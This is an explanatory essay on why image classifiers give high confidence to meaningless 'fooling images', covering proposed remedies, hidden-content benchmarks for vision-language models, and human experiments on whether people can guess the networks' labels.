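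Not all classifiers behave this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored points, and each unit's response falls toward zero as the distance grows. When the input is far from all the stored points, every class has a score near zero, so softmax gives each digit about 10%. Hein and colleagues also prove this, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that an RBF network made no errors on their noise samples.

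However, these units perform worse on ordinary pictures. They don't handle variation in the input well, average confidence on real test digits was only 60.6%, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trouble training deeper versions. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) describes a deep network that ends in such units and can reject an input, and reports that it resisted several attacks. Linear output layers nevertheless remained standard.

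### Teaching the network to give no answer

The most direct remedy is to train the network to reject images that belong to no class. If these images fill some of the empty space, the regions for the real classes should shrink. This worked almost perfectly in Roos's three-pixel example. After training on random noise labelled "null", the network confined each kind of ramp to a small region around the real examples.

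Roos then tried the method on MNIST with three kinds of null picture: random noise, the average of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Noise alone gave little protection against perturbed digits. With averaged and shuffled digits, the network almost never mistook a perturbed digit for another digit, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed near 99%. It also rarely gave a digit label to pictures altered until they no longer looked like any digit, which are close to fooling images. But it rejected many perturbed digits that people could still read easily. Roos also made all the perturbed pictures using a network without null training, so none were designed to fool the network under test. New searches by Nguyen and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues often found fooling images again, even for networks retrained with a "fooling" class.

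Hein and colleagues tested a version that needs no extra class. They used noise for half of the training pictures and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the usual classes on those pictures. In a stronger version, a program altered each noise picture to make the network as confident as possible, and training then lowered the confidence on the altered picture. The table gives the average top confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs, ships and trucks.

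| Pictures shown to the network | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Training with altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographed house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

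Training with plain noise made the network less confident about plain noise, but a short search nearby found images that brought its confidence back to 98.5%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same with digits. The stronger version of the training kept confidence low under this search, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not lower confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects, which suggests that the two problems need separate remedies. The theorem also still applied, although noise now had to be multiplied by a median of 45.3, instead of 8.1, to reach 99.9% confidence.

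### Generative classifiers

A classifier that models how pictures arise should assign static a low probability, p(image). In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because generative models did not yet work well on such large pictures. In an early test on digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one generative model misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of perturbed ones. Other researchers then found that generative models sometimes assign a higher probability to pictures from an unrelated collection than to pictures like those they were trained on. If p(image) can be high for the wrong pictures, it is an unreliable basis for lowering a classifier's confidence.

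Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step, have revived the idea. Researchers can use one as a classifier by checking which label best helps it account for a picture. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers outperform ordinary ones on familiar data and when conditions change in realistic ways, but that the computation needed to run them is "impractically high". *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) summarises other work in which diffusion classifiers made errors similar to people's, relied less on misleading cues and resisted adversarial attacks.

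That list does not include low confidence on fooling images. A generative classifier that only compares the labels with one another still has a closed label set, and the example with 10^−500 and 10^−505 still applies to it. To reject static, it would also need a reliable estimate of how likely the picture is under any label.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach keeps the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that flags pictures unlike the training data. Some detectors flag pictures that the classifier labels with low confidence, but these tend to miss fooling images because the search selects for high confidence. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common adjustment, doesn't solve this. Dividing by 2 cuts a lead of 11.4 to 5.7 and the confidence to 97%, but if an input can keep moving outward, as in the theorem, the lead eventually grows enough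 to offset division by any constant.

Other detectors look at the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores, and flag a picture if these lie far from those of the training pictures. This is more promising against static, because a picture can get a high score without having normal features. But the network learned only the features needed to separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats.

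Li and colleagues conclude that both types of detector measure the wrong thing, because an ordinary picture can have an uncertain label and a completely unfamiliar one can have an obvious label. They extend the criticism to larger models, an added "unseen" class and generative models, and see no easy fix. This seems right in principle, though a dog among cats is much harder to detect than static. A detector with no guarantee might still catch most fooling images, at least until someone designs a search to get past it.

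How well a detector works also depends on how the classifier was trained, which earlier tests mostly left out. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 models trained in different ways, using eight collections of unfamiliar pictures, some of them synthetic. Many detectors did well with standard training but worse with other methods. The performance of detectors that used richer information from inside the network declined less.

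### Randomness in the weights

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, although many other values would fit the training pictures about as well. A Bayesian network keeps a range of plausible values and averages the predictions they give. These predictions should agree near the training data and differ far from it, where nothing constrained them, so the average should be less confident there.

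*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that averaging over plausible networks limits the confidence of a two-class ReLU classifier. Its approximation divides the score by √(1 + (π/8) × variance), where the variance measures how much the plausible networks disagree about the score. As a picture moves far from the training data, the score grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the divisor, so confidence levels off.

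For example, suppose the score is 3 times the distance and the typical disagreement is 2 times the distance. As the distance grows, an ordinary network's confidence would approach 100%, while the averaged confidence never exceeds about 92%. Treating only the last layer's weights this way is enough, and the approximation leaves the predicted labels unchanged. However, at a distance of 1, the averaging in this example also lowers the confidence from 95% to 87%. More randomness gives more protection far from the data but makes the network less sure about ordinary pictures.

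A ceiling of 92% would still be far too high for static. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers acknowledge that their earlier networks could still be overconfident far from the data. They add another source of uncertainty, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The disagreement then outgrows the score, and the confidence falls to an even split.

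Both results concern inputs that can move outward without limit, so they guarantee little about static within the normal range of brightness. In that range, the plausible networks may agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve digit networks started from different random weights, and the group still misread 91.1% of the digits perturbed to fool it. Li and colleagues objected more broadly in 2025 that Bayesian methods and groups of networks still don't directly measure whether a picture comes from outside the training data.

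### Confidence and content

Theory explains why a network can be nearly certain about a picture that people find meaningless, but it doesn't establish whether noise that the network labels as a 4 actually contains a faint 4.

Inspecting the weights does not settle the question either, even in the simplest case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Because it was linear, they knew exactly which changes to a picture would shift its answer most. People could not readily connect the pattern of those changes with 3s or 7s, although the classifier got 98.4% of ordinary examples right. *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* describes a similar contrast in a small digit network. The pictures that most strongly activated its units looked like random noise. But averages of the real digits, with more weight on those that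 activated a unit strongly, looked much more like the features one would expect a digit reader to use.

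## Fooling images as a search for a hidden digit

On the hidden-digit reading, a digit reader classifies which digit an image shows, not whether it shows one at all. The matching instruction for a person would be "find the hidden digit", which, like the network's training, assumes there is one. Given that assumption, the network's label may be quite sensible, but it may also mean very little if it comes from the assumption and not from anything in the picture.

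### Which digit, and whether there is one

The two questions can have very different answers for the same picture. Suppose that a picture is 10,000 times as likely to arise if it contains a 4 as it is if it is pure noise, but only 0.1 times as likely if it contains any one of the other nine digits. If all ten digits are equally common, the answer to "which digit?" is:

probability of a 4 = 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 99.99%

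The answer to "is there a 4 here at all?" also depends on how often such pictures contain a 4. Suppose there is one picture with a 4 for every million pictures of pure noise. Multiplying these prior odds by 10,000 gives odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. The same observer could therefore answer "99.99%" to one question and "1%" to the other without contradiction.

The first calculation leaves out the possibility of pure noise, so it could give one digit a probability of 99.99% even if the picture was evidence against there being any digit. The weaker version of the hidden-digit reading is only that the network's confidence is calculated on the assumption that there is a digit. The stronger version, that the static really does contain something like a 4, needs separate evidence.

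The word "hidden" also goes beyond what the network learned. MNIST digits are plain strokes on a blank background, and the training pictures include no examples of a 4 under heavy noise. A more literal version of the network's task would be "This is one of the clean handwritten digits in the collection. Which one is it?" A sensible person shown static would answer that it isn't one of them. The instruction to find something hidden suits photographs better, because the labelled object in a photograph usually shares the picture with a background.

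Nobody hid a 4 in the static, either. If it contains one, the search happened to build it. Among pictures of pure noise, the ratio that favours a 4 averages exactly 1, so at most one picture in 10,000 can have a ratio of 10,000 or more. A ratio that high is rare for a single noise picture but not for a search that tries thousands of candidates and builds on the best ones. Someone who knows that such a search produced the picture should therefore not take the high ratio as a sign that anyone put a digit there.

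### How much a faint pattern can tell

A pattern too faint for people to see can justify near certainty, as an idealised example shows. In a picture of random noise, each pixel varies independently around the same average, following a bell curve. The pattern consists of 100 pixels brightened by half a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation). One of these pixels alone gives almost no evidence of the pattern, because it is brighter than the average noise level 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary pixel.

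Evidence from independent pixels adds up when it is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A pixel raised by d standard deviations contributes d²/2 on average in favour of "raised" over "ordinary". With d = 0.5 this is 0.125, which multiplies the odds by only 1.13, but 100 such pixels contribute 12.5. If a rival pattern would have raised 100 other pixels by the same amount, those pixels look ordinary, which counts against the rival by another 12.5. The expected log-odds in favour of the true pattern are therefore 25, which corresponds to odds of about 70 billion to 1. Noise typically shifts the log-odds by about 7, so the rival comes out ahead in only about one picture in 5,000.

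The evidence that there is any pattern is much weaker. The expected log-odds favoring a pattern over pure noise are only 12.5, or about 270,000 to 1. With prior odds of one to a million, the probability that there is a pattern is about 21%.

Real digits are harder to tell apart than this. Ten non-overlapping patterns of 100 pixels would not fit in a 784-pixel MNIST image, and a 4 and a 9 share many of their strokes. Only the pixels where two digits differ help distinguish them. If two patterns share 70 of their 100 pixels, 60 pixels differ, and the expected log-odds fall from 25 to 7.5, or odds of about 1,800 to 1. The wrong digit then appears more likely in about one picture in 40.

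Whether a person could see the pattern depends on where the raised pixels are. If they form a broad stroke, averaging each block of three by three pixels cuts the noise to a third, and the stroke stands out by 1.5 standard deviations instead of 0.5. Blurring the picture, shrinking it or stepping back has much the same effect. If the raised pixels are scattered, with one in each block, averaging leaves them about 0.17 standard deviations above their surroundings. A person then couldn't see the pattern, although a program designed to add up the right pixels could still detect it in the original picture.

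So a perfect observer could be almost certain about a picture that people cannot read. LeNet is not a perfect observer, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain perturbed images with the same kind of sum. The sum can be equally large whether the pixels outline a 4 or only happen to have large weights.

### Three things "hidden" could mean

The static might contain a faint but complete 4 that stretches across the picture, with each stroke slightly different from the noise around it, as in the broad-stroke example.

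A fooling image might instead contain a small cluster of pixels that resembles a 4 or part of one, while the rest of the picture has little effect on the network's classification. The small-region account describes this case.

A fooling image might instead contain diagnostic pixels that form no digit. Some pixels are especially useful for telling 4s from other digits. For example, the gap between the upper arms of an open 4 is blank, while the top of a 9 closes it with ink. A picture could have the right values at many such pixels without containing any recognisable stroke. The noise-like pictures that most strongly activated the units in *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* may be of this kind. The paper calculates them by adding up the weights along every path from each pixel to the unit, which doesn't require neighbouring pixels to form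 a line.

These possibilities predict different results:

| Test | Faint digit | Digit-like patch | Diagnostic pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging many evolved images of one class | A recognisable digit appears | A small digit appears if the patch stays in one place; otherwise a blur | A stable pattern appears, but no digit |
| Covering one region at a time | The score falls gradually | The score collapses when the cover hides the patch | The score falls gradually if the pixels are spread out |
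| Transfer | Works on most good digit readers | Works on networks that accept small or off-centre digits | Works mainly on networks with similar training |
| Forced choice by people | Above chance, and better after blurring | Above chance if people find the patch | Near chance |

If covering half of an image halves the top digit's lead in score over the others, a confidence of 99.99% falls only to 97%. Someone who recorded only the percentages might conclude that the covered half had hardly mattered.

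Testing whether an image also fools other networks helps to distinguish all three possibilities from an accident of one network's weights. The patterned images that transferred between digit networks are unlikely to be pure accidents, but networks trained on the same digits could respond to the same diagnostic pixels as easily as to a faint digit. Forced-choice tests on people are a more direct way to test between these two explanations, though people might also use a diagnostic feature, such as where most of the ink lies, without seeing a digit.

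### Averaging a thousand evolved 2s

The blog post *My artificial neural networks are not human* describes an informal experiment from November 2015 that tried the averaging test. The author trained a small network that read about 98% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Adjusting random pictures by following the network's gradients gave disappointing results, so the author wrote an evolutionary search that combined pixels from pairs of high-scoring pictures and added random changes. The search often produced pictures that scored more than 99.99% for the chosen digit. None was clearly recognisable, but most had some structure near the middle.

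The author guessed that averaging many pictures of the same class would cancel the noise and leave any pattern the search had been building. The 2s evolved fastest, so the author made 1,000 of them. The average was not obviously a 2, but, in the author's words, "you can sort of see it". Some pixels near the middle, beside the dark strokes, were also whiter than the grey background. These pixels fit both the faint-digit and the diagnostic-pixel explanations, because they could belong to a faint 2 or mark places where other digits would have ink.

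A second run made the search produce pictures that match real digits in their range of brightness and in how much neighbouring pixels differ. The average of 1,000 of these pictures looked more like a 2, though the right side of its curve and its bottom stroke were too long. This result is weaker evidence about the network, because the new rules favour smooth strokes over static whatever the network has learned, and the author's code took the target statistics from real 2s.

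Even the first average is limited evidence of a hidden digit. The author knew which digit to expect, examined only the 2s and had no control picture. Averaging 1,000 pictures also cuts independent noise by a factor of about 32, so it can reveal a pattern that is barely present in any one of them. If 100 pixels are raised by only 0.05 standard deviations in each picture, they stand out in the average by about 1.6 standard deviations of the remaining noise, enough for the shape to show. In a single picture, the same pixels give expected log-odds of only 0.25 against a separate rival pattern, or odds of about 1.3 to 1, so something else would have to explain the network's 99.99% confidence. A recognisable average would therefore show that the search moves pictures towards a 2, but not that each picture contains enough of a 2 to justify its label.

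Another result in the post complicates the patch explanation. The author drew a 2 that reached the edges of the picture, and the network labelled it a 5 with more than 99.9% confidence. It labelled a smaller 2 correctly. The author suspects that the large drawing failed because it lacked the blank border found in most training pictures. This compares only two drawings, in different styles, but if the network is this sensitive to size, it might not recognise a miniature 4 surrounded by noise.

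The network's outputs also did not have to add up to 100%. When the author drew a large, readable 9, the highest output was about 2%, for a 3, so the network had in effect rejected the digit. The same network gave evolved noise more than 99.99%, so the effect does not depend on softmax. But removing softmax does not remove the assumption that there is a digit, because every training picture that was not a 2 was some other digit.

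### The noisy baseball

In an online discussion in 2015, several people worked through the case for hidden content. The writer whose essay had started the discussion compared the network to a person who sees a picture flash by and must press a button for its category. There is no button for "noisy image" or "wavy lines", so the person has to press one of the others. (The short viewing time is a separate part of the comparison.)

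Another participant suggested, in what he called wild speculation, that a network trained only on pictures of objects learns to ignore whatever doesn't match an object. He thought some of the static pictures had small patches that faintly resembled their labels, and that he might agree with the network if his vision ignored everything else and he knew far less about the world. As a remedy, he proposed training with labels such as "empty scene", "too noisy" and "simple geometric pattern".

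A third participant replied that this would not prevent new fooling images, because any training set is tiny compared with the number of possible pictures. The retraining experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support him for digits but much less for ImageNet. He added that human vision might be fooled in a similar way, but people would insist that the picture really did look like a baseball.

The main objection was that a person who sees a baseball can say why, by pointing to the white circle and the curved rows of stitches. People can also see a kettle in a cloud without believing one is there. The reply was that the network's label has a reason too, a slight tendency in every pixel. The critic answered that this explanation would be as complicated as the network itself and could change completely after a small change to the colours.

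This led to the best argument for the faint-digit explanation. If you add noise to a photograph of a baseball until people can no longer see the ball, the information may still be there, and a noise-reduction program might recover it. A search that changes static pixel by pixel may be building such an image. The critic accepted that this was possible and said that a network that worked this way would be amazingly robust, but he thought it much more likely that the search was exploiting the network's weaknesses.

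The 100-pixel example supports part of the noisy-baseball argument by showing that a picture can justify near certainty without being readable. However, the search produces a baseball only if the network's score already measures resemblance to one, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. The argument also suggests a test: if the static contains a faint digit made of connected strokes, noise reduction should help people see it, whereas scattered diagnostic pixels would become harder to detect.

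### Hidden pictures that people find and models miss

If networks were simply better than people at finding faint shapes, they should do well on pictures in which someone really has hidden something. Unlike static, these pictures have a known correct answer. Researchers can now make them easily with ControlNet, an add-on for image generators that makes the light and dark areas of a scene follow a template. A street scene, for example, can spell out a word that people can read by squinting or stepping back.

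In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 pictures of this kind, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. They tested 11 vision-language models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the hidden objects, they asked whether the picture contained any other, hidden content, which is close to the matching instruction for people. No model got more than 5.36% right on either half. When a model failed, they named the hidden word or object and asked whether it was there. The best result after these hints was 10.71%.

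Shrinking the pictures to 32–128 pixels raised the scores to 91.07–100%. In a test on one picture, changing the brightness and contrast almost never helped. Li, Cai and Wang conclude that the models see too much fine detail and miss the overall shape. They report no score for people, though they chose a ControlNet strength at which they judged the hidden content perceptible.

Later tests confirm the failure at full size but not the near-perfect remedy. For *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a system that checks online images for forbidden content. The pictures contain hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans. Six people copied out the text and scored 98.6 out of 100, with partial credit for near misses. The table shows how four current models did on the same pictures at full size, at one-eighth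 of their width and height, and at 40 by 40 pixels.

| Model | Full size | One-eighth size | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |

Peng and colleagues also tested these models on HC-Bench. The scores ranged from 1.8 to 5.4 at full size and from 12.5 to 33.9 at one-eighth size, far below the 91% or more in the original study. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, report that shrinking the pictures lowered a small model's accuracy on HC-Bench from 17.0% to 2.7%. These studies used different models, picture sizes and procedures. The hints may also matter, because a model that answers "yes" to a question containing the right word may not have read that word in the picture.

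Scoring also makes a large difference. Chen and Soydaner reached 98.2% on HC-Bench by showing the same small model seven processed versions of each picture, but they counted a success if the model answered correctly on any version. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the seven-version method on hidden outlines in their own collection of 6,000 pictures. At least one of the seven answers was correct for 45.1% of the outlines. When a vote among the seven decided the final answer, accuracy fell to 19.4%.

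Liu and colleagues also report a real case similar to the noisy baseball. They trained a small network to reconstruct the template from the finished picture, then gave the reconstruction to a vision-language model. At the weakest ControlNet strength, 1.0, the model named 1.1% of the outlines from the original pictures and 45.4% from the reconstructions. Li, Cai and Wang had found that people could not perceive hidden content below a strength of 1.2. The two studies used different versions of the image generator, so their strengths are not exactly comparable, but a suitably trained network can evidently recover shapes that are very hard to see.

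Expectation may help too. When Liu and colleagues replaced hidden words with anagrams, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method. They caution that rearranging the letters also changes the word's shape. Still, some successful readings may have come from completing a partly visible word, much as someone told to find a digit may complete a partly visible stroke.

#### Knowing that something is there

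Peng and colleagues tested whether one model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost the hidden text at the start of processing. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers in its image-processing layers without changing the model. The classifiers distinguished pictures with hidden text from matched pictures without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.956 to 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They were much worse at identifying the character, with a best score of 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters. Using only the parts of the picture that the character covered raised the Chinese score to 0.774.

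This is almost the reverse of the static 4. LeNet outputs a digit but has no output for "no digit", whereas the vision-language model's layers carry clear information about whether there is text but much less about what the text is. The information about whether there is text doesn't reliably reach the answer either, since vision-language models often answer that such pictures contain none.

*IllusionBench+* (2025) found a similar gap with Ishihara plates, the colour-blindness tests in which coloured dots form a number. The model Qwen-VL-Plus got 98% of true-or-false questions right, close to the human level, but did worse when it had to choose among several answers. The gap between models and people can therefore look smaller when the question is easier.

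A false assumption in the question can also make a model's answers worse. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on pictures that resemble well-known optical illusions but contain no illusion. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 called most of them illusions. Their performance on these pictures and on ordinary control pictures dropped sharply when the question stated that the picture was a visual illusion. These are older models, but the result shows that a false assumption can affect the answer even when a model is free to reject it.

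#### What the failures mean for fooling images

The models can answer that nothing is hidden, but overusing that answer is unlikely to be the whole reason they fail. In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) hid digits in natural-looking scenes. People identified 96.69% of the digits and Gemini identified 21.82%, so Gemini was missing information that people could use. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

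Extra training can reduce this failure, however. Chen and Soydaner report that a version of CLIP trained further on this task identified 91.80% of the same kind of hidden digits without blurring or shrinking. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with shrunken copies and correct transcriptions, and its score on the full-size profile photos rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Both results weaken the idea that an ordinary classifier is already searching for hidden content. Networks seem to need training to find such content well, and the 2014 networks learned only from ordinary digits and photographs.

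The experiments also suggest why people and models miss different things. When Peng and colleagues removed the fine detail from the picture but kept the number of image pieces fixed, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 29.2 to 67.0, so the fine texture had been interfering with its recognition of the larger shapes. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes a related failure in which people can read two pieces of text printed on top of each other, but the models read only one. If a network relies heavily on fine detail, it could miss a large word that people can see and also respond to a fine pattern that people dismiss as noise. This fits the idea that fooling images contain diagnostic pixels better than the idea that they contain a faint digit.

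But the pictures in both kinds of test were chosen because people and networks were likely to disagree about them. A fooling image, by definition, seems meaningless to people and gets high confidence from a network. The profile photos contain text that people can read but the checking system tends to miss. Neither collection shows whether people or networks are better at finding hidden things in general.

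The comparison is also weaker for MNIST than for ImageNet. An MNIST picture is 28 pixels wide, smaller than the shrunken pictures in which vision-language models could often read the hidden words. LeNet therefore has much less fine texture to distract it from a digit's overall shape, and the static that fooled it could still contain a faint 4. The static that fooled AlexNet has more than 80 times as many pixels, so the results make it less likely that a faint object spread over the whole picture explains the error.

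## Tests of whether people can guess the network's label

Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable without testing this on people. Zhou and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, ran that test. They told people that a machine had named the object in each image and that its answers were sometimes surprising, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. People had to pick from the options on the screen, which did not include "noise" or "nothing".

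A forced choice can detect knowledge that is too weak for people to volunteer. Someone who would never call an orange-yellow blob a bagel may still choose "bagel" over "pinwheel". Some answers will match the network's label by luck, so a score must be compared with chance, the rate at which blind guesses would match. Chance is 50% with two labels and 12.5% with eight. The wrong labels, called foils, also affect the score, because a person can find the right answer just by rejecting a foil that doesn't fit.

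Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. They excluded anyone who quit early or whose median response took less than a second, and report that every result held without these exclusions.

### Patterned images

Four of the experiments used the same 48 indirectly encoded images, with labels from AlexNet. In the simplest experiment, 200 people saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 images.

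A random foil is often easy to reject. As Zhou and Firestone recognised, a golden blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel just because of its colour. So they ran a second version in which the foil was AlexNet's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the bagel image. Average agreement fell to 62%, but people still favoured the top-ranked label for 71% of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate closely competing labels.

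Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, dispute this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They point out that AlexNet generally gave its first choice more than 99% confidence, which left less than 1% for its second choice. There is no particular reason why people should find that second label the hardest to reject.

In the third version, people saw all 48 labels at once. They agreed with AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with 2.1% by chance. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. According to Dujmović and colleagues, it was the most popular answer for only a quarter of them.

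The last version dropped the story about a machine and asked "What is this?" Agreement was again about 10%, so the instruction to think like a machine had made little difference. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post reanalyzing the published data, suggests that even in the earlier versions, people may have been naming what the images looked like to them. People still had to answer with one of the 48 labels, however, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily identify the classes without some idea of the options.

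### Static

Zhou and Firestone tested eight directly encoded images, which looked like static but which AlexNet had labelled as objects such as a robin or a centipede. In each trial, all eight images were on the screen, and a label appeared beside five photographs of the object it named. The person picked the image that best matched the label, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

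People matched an average of 2.3 of the eight images (29%) to the network's label, and 81% of people scored above chance. They matched every image more often than the 12.5% expected by chance, and for six images the label they chose most often was the network's. Someone who recognised one image and guessed the other seven would average 1.9 matches, and someone who recognised two would average 2.75. So the typical person either got a usable clue from one or two images or got a little from several.

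People may have guessed the label from the small, often central "object" that Zhou and Firestone noticed in these images. The blog post calls these objects "quite pronounced". The result is the best evidence from tests on people for the small-region account of static, but Zhou and Firestone didn't cover the objects, show them on their own or check whether the network's confidence depended on them. People might have matched a reddish patch to a robin's breast while the network responded to something else.

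Agreement rose from about 23% on the first trial to about 35% on the last, according to the line the blog post fits to the data. Zhou and Firestone see this as a practice effect and suggest that training might make people better at the task. The blog post suggests instead that, because the same eight images stayed in view, people could remember which ones they had already used and rule them out.

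Elimination could account for some of the rise, but it can't raise agreement above chance by itself. Someone who guesses blindly and never picks the same image twice still has a 12.5% chance of a match on every trial. Crossing images off helps only people who have already made some correct matches. Agreement was also nearly twice the chance level on the first trial, when nobody could have eliminated anything.

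The blog post also reports that only 8.4% of people were above chance when each person's score was tested separately. This is far below 81%, but eight answers can show little about one person. With the statistical settings in the post's code, a person needed at least five matches to count as above chance, which about one in 800 people guessing blindly would get. The 8.4% is therefore far more than luck would produce, but it doesn't show how many of the others could see something.

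Zhou and Firestone also suggest that if one treated people's choices as votes and applied something like softmax to them, the group too could end up "highly confident" that a piece of static was a robin. The arithmetic is correct, since a steep enough formula turns any lead into near certainty. But that confidence would come from combining a whole crowd's choices with a formula chosen afterwards, and no individual in the experiment reported being sure.

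### Altered digits and corner patches

The remaining experiments used perturbed images, in which people can still recognize the original object and have to guess the network's incorrect label. One set consisted of 100 handwritten digits that other researchers had altered, changing up to 14% of the pixels, until LeNet misclassified them. People had to choose from the nine other digits. Their choices matched LeNet's label 16% of the time on average, compared with 11.1% expected by chance.

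*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* found that a large share of the answers were "8", whatever the network's label was. An 8 is a natural guess for someone who may not give the obvious answer, because it shares many strokes with other digits. This habit can't by itself explain the above-chance agreement with the network. If the network's wrong labels were spread evenly over the digits, always answering 8 would give only the chance score. But the habit suggests that many answers had little to do with how the image was altered.

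People did much better with images made by LaVAN ("localized and visible adversarial noise"), an attack that alters a small patch of a picture and leaves the main object untouched. It can make a network label a subway train as a milk can by changing only 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the picture. Zhou and Firestone used 22 photographs with a patch in the bottom right corner, all of which the network Inception V3 had misclassified with more than 75% confidence. People chose between the network's label and another label picked at random, with photographs of both classes for reference. They agreed with the network 73% of the time, and agreement was above the 50% chance level for every image.

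A possible reason is that some of the patches look like miniature versions of the class the network names. LaVAN had noted this resemblance, and the blog post gives a fish and a milk jug as examples. In these cases, a small region resembles the class, determines the network's label and is visible to people who look for it, as the small-region account says. The result still points to a weakness in the network, because a train fills most of the photograph and "train" is on the list of labels, yet a corner patch determines the label. The result also can't be assumed to apply to static, because the attack was designed to change only a corner, while the search for static could change any pixel.

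The eighth experiment used computer models of objects such as turtles and oranges, with surface textures that changed the network's label when the objects were viewed from several angles. People's agreement with the network was 60%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Nearly everyone, or nearly always?

Most of Zhou and Firestone's headline figures are percentages of people. In the first experiment, "98% of people were above chance" means that 98% of them agreed with AlexNet on more than half of the 48 images, not that they agreed with it 98% of the time. If every person had agreed with AlexNet on 25 of the 48 images, 100% of people would have been above chance, with an average agreement of only 52%.

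The gap is wider with 48 labels. Chance is one match in 48 trials, so two matches put a person above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who made exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would score above chance under this rule. In the real experiments 88% and 90% did, but none of the 335 people agreed with AlexNet on half of the images.

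The table shows Zhou and Firestone's counts alongside the averages that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data. To correct for guessing, the fourth column gives the share of pictures that people would need to recognise to reach the average if they guessed blindly on the rest.

| Pictures and choice | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing | People above chance | Images above chance |
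|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, one random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 48% | 98% | 94% |
| Patterned, network's second choice as foil | 61.6% | 50% | 23% | 91% | 71% |
| Patterned, 48 labels, guess the machine | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% | 88% | 79% |
| Patterned, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% | 90% | 81% |
| Static, eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% | 81% | 100% |
| Perturbed digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% | 89% | 73% |
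| Photographs with a corner patch, one random foil | 73.5% | 50% | 47% | 87% | 100% |
| Textured 3D objects, one random foil | 59.6% | 50% | 19% | 83% | 78% |

The first four rows use the same images, yet the corrected figure falls from 48% to 8%, so it can't measure only how many images people recognised. Much of the agreement in the first row must have come from people ruling out a foil that didn't fit the image, which helps far more when there is one foil than when there are 47.

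Both kinds of figure are valid, but a count of people is suited to refuting the claim "totally unrecognisable", while measuring how much people and networks agree calls for an average. Firestone makes the case for the count in the peer reviews that eLife published with the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. The journal lists him as a reviewer, and he is evidently the first one, who mentions a letter that Nguyen wrote "to us". He compares the experiments with a trial of a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet has an effect, however little each of them loses. Readers can still mistake the count for the average, and Zhou and Firestone's phrase "surprisingly universal agreement" makes that easy to do.

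### Changing the foils and the images

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers first answered Zhou and Firestone in a 2019 conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*. They concluded that people's agreement with networks can range from well below chance to well above it, depending on the choice of images and labels. The 2020 study supports this with five new experiments, each with 200 people.

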